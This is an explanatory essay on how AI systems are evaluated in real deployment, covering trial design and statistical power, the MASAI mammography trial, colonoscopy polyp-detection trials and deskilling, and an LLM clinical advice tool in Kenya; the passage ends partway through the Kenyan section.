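# Real-world deployment studies of AI: what they show, and why they are hard to automate

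## What a deployment study is and what it adds to a laboratory test

A deployment study measures what happens when people or institutions use an AI system in real work or ordinary life. A benchmark, the more common kind of test, scores a system's outputs on a fixed set of tasks, usually automatically. For a medical AI system, the benchmark might be a few thousand exam questions with an answer key. A deployment study would give the same system to working doctors and measure an outcome patients care about, such as how many of them recovered. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how it affects recovery, but most of the published evidence is about performance on exam questions.

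In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) illustrates the difference between a laboratory test and a deployment study with two studies of software that summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Francesco Moramarco and colleagues first had clinicians listen to mock consultations, with an actor as the patient, and timed them as they corrected summaries written by several models. Moramarco later gave a single system to 20 clinicians and, over seven months, timed them as they corrected its summaries of consultations with real patients. Correcting a summary took 9% less time than writing one by hand had taken. Reiter notes in *AI for Healthcare*, a blog post from August 2026, that these clinicians spent about a tenth of their time on reports, so the tool saved them about 1% of their working time.

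A system can also score very well in a laboratory test and change nothing once it is deployed. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads referral letters and picks out the patients who urgently need a heart specialist. On 2,000 old letters, it agrees with a panel of cardiologists 96% of the time. But a nurse already reads the letters each morning and catches nearly all the urgent ones, and the clinic has only eleven appointments a day. A year later, patients wait as long as before, because the program sorts letters accurately but doesn't add appointments. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes similar problems in two promising systems for public services, which ran into trouble over approvals, data access, staffing and fit with existing work. Testing the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems.

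Benchmarks are still useful because they are repeatable and allow a fair comparison between models, as Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*. Reiter would use them to rule out systems that score badly, but considers a good score only a weak reason to adopt one. Some effects also can't be measured by a benchmark. *CIRCLE* (2026) gives the example of people who come to rely on a chatbot in ways that harm them, where the harm builds up over many conversations and can't be traced to any single answer.

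### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has had words for a similar gap for decades. Efficacy is a treatment's effect under trial conditions, with selected participants, training and close supervision, while effectiveness is its effect in routine use, where patients have other illnesses and staff are busy. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* traces the idea to Archie Cochrane in 1971 and the definitions to a 1986 paper by Brian Flay. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* adds that efficacy concerns the people who actually receive an intervention, and effectiveness concerns everyone who is offered it. An office worker who has a licence for an AI assistant but never opens it therefore lowers the assistant's effectiveness without affecting its efficacy. Most real trials mix the two, so the terms describe the ends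 of a scale.

In Flay's terms, a treatment must be efficacious to be effective, but it can be efficacious and still fail in routine use. So when a study in routine use finds no effect, and nobody has first run a trial under good conditions, the reason is unclear. If a tutoring program doesn't change a school's marks, it may be unable to teach, or the pupils may have hardly used it. A high benchmark score can't replace the missing trial, because a benchmark doesn't test pupils. It shows that the program produces good explanations, but not whether a child learns from them, even under ideal conditions.

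### The main designs

To find out what an AI system changed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which they can't observe directly. They usually do this with a control group of people, tasks or sites that go without the system. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the system at random. Large enough groups will then be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference too big to be explained by chance can be attributed to the system.

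Software is well suited to random assignment. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests giving access to a random group of staff, giving a random group early access, or giving everyone access and encouraging only some to use the tool. The weak point is that people in the control group may use another AI tool on their phones. The trial then compares one AI tool with another and understates the effect.

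Chance always has some effect on a study's results, so researchers report a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, which is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. In a trial of an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reported odds of treatment failure 0.77 times as high with the adviser as without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data therefore fit anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

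The width of the interval depends largely on the number of participants, which researchers choose with statistical power in mind. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. This gives 80% power at the usual 5% threshold for significance. If treatment fails in 2% of patients and an AI system cuts that to 1%, a trial needs about 2,400 patients per group. If the system cuts it only to 1.5%, the trial needs about 11,000 per group. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's handbook on evaluation, warns that small trials can miss real effects and can also find effects that don't exist.

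Randomising individual patients is sometimes unsuitable. A doctor who reads the AI system's advice about one patient may remember it when treating a similar patient in the control group. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole groups to a trial arm together, such as all the patients of one clinician. This reduces statistical power, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a group. With 90 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.01, a trial of 9,000 patients provides about as much information as one that randomises 4,800 patients individually.

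Organisations often roll out an AI system before anyone thinks of studying it. Researchers can then compare users with non-users, but without randomisation a selection effect may distort the result, because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Programmers who volunteer for a new coding assistant, for example, may be keen ones who would have sped up anyway. Researchers can match each user with a similar non-user, or compare how much each group changed over the same months. These methods correct for differences that were recorded, which rarely include enthusiasm.

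A before-and-after study, such as Moramarco's study of the 20 clinicians, compares the same people or sites before and after the system arrives. It is cheap because the organisation often collects the figures anyway, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those months, such as a new manager, a flu season or people improving with practice. HM Treasury accepts direct observation without a control group only where nothing else would have changed, which is rarely true in hospitals and software firms. Its example is a project that brings water to a village, after which households spend less time fetching it.

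Analysis of usage records involves no comparison. Every deployed system produces logs as a by-product, and they record what very large numbers of real users did, including things no researcher would have thought to test, but not what those users would have done otherwise. Reiter cites a system that alerts bank staff to news about companies that owe the bank money. People checked 3,500 of its alerts and found that 23% contained new and useful information, but that figure doesn't measure whether the bank lost less money. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when such by-product data can support a claim about how well a system works.

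An incident report describes a single case in which a system did harm or nearly did. It shows that such a failure can happen but gives little indication of how often, because nobody has counted the uses that went well or the harms that went unreported. Incident reports are still useful because trials often miss rare failures. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test text-generating systems, Reiter (2026) says it would be unacceptable for a medical language model to give harmful output in 0.1% of cases. A trial of such a model with 300 patients, one output each, would have about a three-in-four chance of producing no harmful output.

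Whatever the design, researchers also choose what to measure. A process measure describes how people did the work, such as the quality of a clinical note or the number of lines of code written. An outcome measure describes whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether patients recovered, software was released or injuries were avoided. Process measures are popular because they are available quickly and software can often collect them, but a better process does not guarantee a better outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) notes that educational AI systems that help students finish immediate tasks often fail to improve what those students remember later.

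External validity is how far a finding holds for other places, people, times and versions of the system. A well-run trial can have weak external validity, partly because the strict rules that make the comparison clean also make the setting unlike ordinary work. In AI trials, the company may also have replaced the model before the results are out. This is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises reading a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration.

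### Six steps, and who does them

To ask what machines can take over, it helps to break a study into six steps: recruiting people and getting their consent, assigning them to groups, using the system, waiting for its effects, measuring the outcome, and interpreting the result. This division is rough; the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the standard for reporting medical trials, has a checklist of 30 items.

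A trial that Reiter and colleagues published in 2001 shows the steps in a deployment study. They had built STOP, a program that wrote personalised letters to help smokers quit. They recruited 2,553 smokers, had each fill in a questionnaire, and randomly assigned them to receive a STOP letter, a fixed letter that was the same for everyone, or a thank-you note. Six months later, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a saliva test. The quit rate was highest among people who had received the fixed letter, though the difference could have been due to chance, and the researchers concluded that STOP did not work. A computer wrote the personalised letters and could have done the random assignment, but most of the other steps needed people, and a faster computer would not have shortened the six-month wait.

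On a benchmark, the same steps take almost no human work. There is nobody to recruit because the tasks are stored in a file, and assignment is simple because every system gets every task. A script runs the systems, the only wait is for computing, and an answer key or another language model marks the results. People still have to build the test and debate what a score means, but a machine can do almost everything else overnight and repeat it for a new model.

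Some deployment studies come close to this. Web companies run A/B tests, which are randomised trials where software sends each visitor to one of two versions of a page. Reiter describes one by Ben Russell and Duncan Gillespie, who split 88,106 visitors to a shopping site between a generic translation system and one customised for the site. The share of visitors who bought something was 8.7% higher with the customised system. The study measured real purchases, yet software could assign the visitors and record the outcome within the visit. Software can record a purchase automatically because it happens on the website, unlike a cured infection.

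The question for the cases that follow is how many of the six steps a machine can do when the AI being studied is in real use. This is a question about automating the studies, not about whether AI will automate people's jobs. *Reality Check* (2025), which argues for new institutions to test AI in the field, leaves it to experience to show which parts of that testing people should automate.

### How rarely anyone measures impact

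Reiter's survey gives a sense of how rare deployment studies are in language technology. He searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main research archive, which held 105,850 papers in March 2025. He first went through the 122 papers in the industry track of a 2024 conference, where studies of real use should be most common, and found 10 that gave figures on impact. He took search terms such as "A/B test" and "deployed" from those papers and applied them to the whole archive. The terms matched 537 papers, of which 41 reported quantitative results from a deployed system. Four industry-track papers that the terms had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

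That is certainly an undercount, because the search terms missed four of the ten papers in the industry track. Allowing for this, Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 0.2%. Of the 45 studies, 37 were A/B tests and one was a clinical trial, Reiter's own trial of STOP. Only 14 got at least half a page and a table or figure. In one typical paper, the researchers described their benchmark results at length but wrote only a few sentences about a live test in which faulty deliveries fell by almost 9%. Reiter would have found the drop in faulty deliveries far more impressive than the benchmark results.

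The 0.1% figure needs careful interpretation because the archive includes much theoretical work that nobody would expect to involve a deployment, as Reiter acknowledges, and leaves out the medical journals, where doctors publish trials of the same technology. The 8% from the industry track is probably the fairer number for applied research. It is still low, even though these authors' employers can put a system into use whenever they like. University researchers usually need a partner to do that.

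Newer reviews of applied fields find similarly low rates of real use, though each defines it differently. *Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 papers on language technology for education and found genuine deployment in 9.8% of them. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies of software that analyses students' comments on their teachers and found 49 in which an intended user had evaluated the result. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviewed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, meaning systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and found 23 small-scale tests and 5 field deployments.

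Even in medicine, which has the strongest tradition of trials, most studies of large language models use exam-style questions or simulated scenarios. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style questions, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Nineteen of the studies that used real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

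## AI in cancer screening: mammograms in Sweden and colonoscopy in routine practice

Cancer screening is one of the few fields where researchers have tested AI in large randomised trials on real patients. Most of the evidence concerns programs that help radiologists read mammograms and programs that point out polyps to doctors during colonoscopies. The main mammogram trial followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Most of the colonoscopy trials counted only what the doctor found during the procedure, and their results have been much harder to reproduce in ordinary practice.

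### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so software that could safely replace part of the second reading would be immediately useful.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a commercial program, Transpara, at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. On mammograms that scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were to display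 the marks only after examining the image themselves. They were instructed to recall women whose mammograms fell in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The radiologists often overruled Transpara, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms it had put in that riskiest category. The trial therefore measured how Transpara and a group of Swedish radiologists performed together, and a test of Transpara alone would have given different results.

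Software also did the random assignment. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image archive assigned 105,934 women to the AI group or the control group after their mammograms. Nineteen were later excluded, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Recruitment took little extra work because the screening programme was already inviting these women. The invitation letter described the trial, the ethics authority waived written consent, and only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally attend screening.

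Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

### Why the researchers had to wait for the main result

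Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Some breast tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and women diagnosed with one get treatment they don't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, which is a more worrying kind, and detection of the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer didn't increase. But the number of cancers detected can't show which women benefited from early detection.

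The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram but the radiologist missed them, and others appeared later. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

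Researchers can count interval cancers only after the screening interval ends. The last women joined in December 2022, so two years of follow-up ran to December 2024, and Hernström and colleagues allowed another six months for diagnoses to reach the cancer registry. The main result appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined.

Testing AI on old mammograms avoids the wait for later diagnoses, because they are already on file. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, researchers ran two versions of the software on archived images. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, and a newer version gave it to 44.5%. These percentages don't measure how many interval cancers AI would prevent, because a high score makes a difference only if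 a radiologist then sees something worth investigating. MASAI's best estimate of the reduction in interval cancers is 12%, and the largest reduction within its confidence interval is 35%.

### The non-inferiority test

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to check that AI-supported reading didn't lead to unacceptably more interval cancers than double reading. The AI did not have to reduce them, because a method that is about as safe and needs 44% fewer readings is worth having. In this kind of trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. MASAI set this margin at 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates (AI-supported to double reading) had to be below 1.20.

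Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

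The confidence interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. Among more than 105,000 women, there were 175 interval cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With rare events, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15. Going 1.96 standard errors either way from 0.88 on the log scale gives the published limits of 0.65 and 1.18. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of interval cancers, which is why the trial needed about 100,000 participants.

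The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The estimate was a 12% fall, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the data are also compatible with no difference. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Lund University's announcement gave the 12% reduction under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, wrote of "significant decreases". A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the 12% as non-significant.

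A 12% reduction may still be real. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group, over ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, including 75 invasive cancers against 89 and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. The difference in aggressive subtypes is larger, but the same calculation gives it an interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain it too.

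### What the trial leaves uncertain

Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity largely follows from the earlier finding that AI-supported reading detected more cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. This was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and any overdiagnosed cancers among them raise the figure without helping anyone. Sánchez (2026),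 in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

It is also unclear how well the results would apply in other countries. MASAI tested one AI product on images from one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall relatively few women. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. Less experienced radiologists might trust a low AI score too readily or recall more women with high scores.

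How radiologists use the program also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues mention two other prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where adding AI raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest the gap may be due to different software, or to MASAI's radiologists being able to see the risk score as they read. MASAI's effect also seemed to grow during the trial, from about 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women to 29% more among all participants. Radiologists may have been learning to work with the program, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the growth could be chance.

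Lång says many Swedish regions have nevertheless started using AI in screening. The trial supports that decision if the aim is to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but it is weaker evidence that AI will reduce the number of cancers that screening misses.

### Polyp detection in trials and in routine use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

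Researchers usually judge CADe by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer. The rate is also quick to measure, because a laboratory can confirm an adenoma soon after the procedure, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. But it is closer to a process measure than an outcome measure, because it describes how well the doctor searched.

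In 2024, Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 patients. HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024) reported that doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without it. The ratio was 1.21, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.28 (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors using CADe also removed almost two more harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies.

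Reviews of routine use from the same period were less encouraging. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* describes a review by Harsh Patel and colleagues that pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. The detection rate was 44% with CADe and 38% without it, with a ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.97 to 1.28). *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy in real-world clinical practice* (Wei, Fay and colleagues, 2023) pooled twelve such studies and found rates of 36.3% with CADe and 35.8% without it, with a ratio of 1.13 (interval 1.01 to 1.28).

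Both reviews are compatible with CADe having a smaller benefit in practice than in trials, and Patel's is also compatible with no benefit. Many readers concluded that CADe works in trials and fails in practice, but the numbers are less clear-cut. Patel's raw difference of six percentage points is close to the eight points in the trials. It was not statistically significant, largely because results varied between studies, and in a third of them doctors did better without CADe. In Wei's review, 36.3% is only about 1% higher than 35.8%, yet the ratio is 1.13. This is probably because the percentages pool all the patients, so the largest studies dominate them, while the ratio averages the results of the separate studies and gives small ones more influence.

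### Two explanations for the gap

Patel and colleagues suggest that doctors in trials feel under pressure to show that CADe works. In nearly all the trials the doctor knew whether it was on, and a doctor who believes in it may search harder when it is. To explain the gap, this extra effort would have to go mainly to the patients with CADe, because simply being in a study should make doctors more careful in both groups. Taghiakbari and colleagues (2023), in *A25 MEASURING THE OBSERVER (HAWTHORNE) EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION RATES*, also describe the evidence that observation improves detection as limited or controversial.

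*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, describes a double-blind trial by Wang and colleagues that tested the role of enthusiasm fairly directly by comparing a real system with a sham one. Detection still rose with the real system, so enthusiasm can't account for the whole benefit, though it could have inflated the results of the other trials.

The other explanation is that confounding from selection effects may have distorted the studies of routine use. Older patients and men have more adenomas, so if a clinic happened to use CADe on younger patients, the software would look worse than it was. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their review. Wei and colleagues compared six studies that collected data as they went along, which usually allows better control, with six that relied on old records. The ratios were 1.15 and 1.12 respectively.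 Only the first was statistically significant, but the two are so close that data quality doesn't seem to explain much.

A better test is a randomised trial under everyday conditions. Three recent ones found almost no difference in adenoma detection with and without AI. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports on one in five outpatient centres, and an abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports on an Asia-Pacific trial. The intervals in the table's last column are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

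| Setting | Patients | Detection with CADe | Detection without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.2) |
| Outpatient centres | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 0.8 (−4.5 to 6.1) |

The hospital trial was too small to rule out the eight-point gain found in the pooled trials. The other two trials do rule it out, though the outpatient trial does so only narrowly. Confounding can't explain these results, so it can't fully explain the gap. But everyday conditions don't always remove the benefit. COLO-DETECT, a pragmatic trial in routine British practice, is among the trials doctors cite as evidence that CADe improves detection.

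Differences between products don't explain the gap well. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials and estimated a ratio of 1.15 for GI Genius, a widely used system. In Wei's four routine-use studies of the same system, the ratio was 0.96. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried GI Genius for three months, and the unit stopped using it after measuring detection rates of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without.

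The doctors' skill may matter more. All three trials in the table involved experienced doctors or centres where detection was already high, and a doctor who misses few polyps has little to gain from software that points them out. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants in such a setting. CADe passed a non-inferiority test, but detection rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup, where the extra adenomas were mostly tiny.

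In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared doctors by experience at three Norwegian clinics. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. With CADe, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among seven inexperienced doctors. Among six experienced doctors it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirteen doctors are too few to settle whether experience matters, and the paper cites an earlier trial in which doctors improved with CADe regardless of experience. Still, skill could explain why a hospital staffed by specialists gains nothing from a product that helps trainees elsewhere.

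### What the guidelines recommend

Expert panels have had to decide whether finding more adenomas is worth the extra procedures that follow. A patient with adenomas usually has to come back for earlier or more frequent check-ups, even if the adenomas were tiny and would probably never have become cancerous.

In *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), a panel of the American Gastroenterological Association accepted that CADe raises adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. It estimated that for every 10,000 people, CADe would lead to 11 fewer bowel cancers, 2 fewer deaths from bowel cancer and 635 more follow-up colonoscopies. That is about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence on cancers and deaths as very low and made no recommendation for or against CADe. The Hospitalist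 (2025) reported that another panel, for the medical journal The BMJ, used the same evidence review and recommended against CADe.

The panels could agree on the trial data and still reach different conclusions because the trials had not measured whether CADe prevents cancer. The detection rate counts a small adenoma the same as a large, dangerous one. In the pooled trials, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of colonoscopies with CADe and 11.5% without, a much smaller gain than for adenomas overall. In the Asia-Pacific trial, doctors found advanced adenomas less often in the CADe group (5.5%) than in the control group (7.6%), though chance could explain that difference.

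*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, draws on a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in colonoscopies without CADe. The letter suggests that CADe's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps, causing them to overlook more serious ones. The study wasn't randomised, and doctors may have used CADe on patients who were less likely to have cancer. But if CADe does distract doctors in this way, the detection rate alone would not reveal it, because the rate would rise even as doctors missed the more important growths.

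Researchers need to follow patients for years, as the MASAI team did, to find out whether CADe prevents cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, identifies the large ACCEPT study as a potential source of evidence on cancer cases and deaths.

### Do doctors get worse without the software?

Some ACCEPT centres have also provided data on whether doctors who get used to CADe become worse at finding polyps without it. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, and Zhou reviews it in detail. Four Polish centres introduced CADe in late 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The study covered only colonoscopies done without CADe, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

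The doctors' adenoma detection rate without CADe fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for this six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. If the doctors did lose some skill, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas, although advanced ones were rare enough that the study could have missed a small change.

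This was a before-and-after study, and other things changed along with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may simply have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, or make clear whether the patients who went without CADe in the second period were chosen at random.

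However, the recorded differences between the patients don't explain the drop. The second group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. The Hospitalist reported that the researchers were surprised to see a larger decline at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Some of that could be regression to the mean, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three, regardless of the software it uses.

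Pedersen's Norwegian study was partly a test of the same idea. The 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without CADe, then with it, and then after the researchers had taken it away. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. Five doctors did better in the last phase, six did worse and two stayed about the same.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without CADe, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline that affected only the smallest ones. And for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of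 finding a polyp.

Other studies are more reassuring but no more conclusive. In the Japanese study, detection without CADe did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with CADe later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

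A loss of skill would also bias trials of CADe. In most of them, the same doctors treat both groups of patients. If using CADe makes doctors less attentive without it, the control group gets worse care than it would have before CADe was introduced, and CADe looks more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, though Zhou points out that confirming it would require checking which doctors in each trial had already used CADe. Soleymanjahi and colleagues propose that future trials randomise doctors instead of patients, which would avoid the problem but require many more doctors than the 13 in Norway or the 19 in Poland.

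## Language-model advice for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

Cancer-screening tools each do one narrow job, while a large language model can comment on almost any patient who walks into a clinic. This makes it potentially more useful but much harder to evaluate, because there is no single outcome to check for, as there is with missed tumours in screening. Some of the best evidence comes from Kenya and Nigeria, where many patients are treated by health workers who aren't physicians. In all three of the main studies, people who read the health workers' notes preferred the ones written with AI advice, but the evidence that patients received better care is much weaker.

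### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult checks the notes that the officers type into an electronic record.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. The record has five important fields: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of its own clinics, and examples of minor and serious mistakes. The reply takes under three seconds on average.

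Each reply has a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red is for serious safety problems and appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

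Unlike people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms, Njeri could examine the patient and judge whether the advice made sense. But the model's advice is based only on what the officer writes. If an officer never asks how long a fever has lasted, the advice can't take that into account.

The freedom to ignore advice also gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version. They found harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations, officers completely removed a risk that had been in their original notes. Penda's own staff had audited 100 outputs of that version and rated none as unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were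 harmful, a sample of 100 would include none by chance only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and OpenAI, studied almost 40,000 visits. They asked 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, to review a random sample of 5,666 of these visits. The physicians didn't know about AI Consult and never met the patients. They read the notes and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

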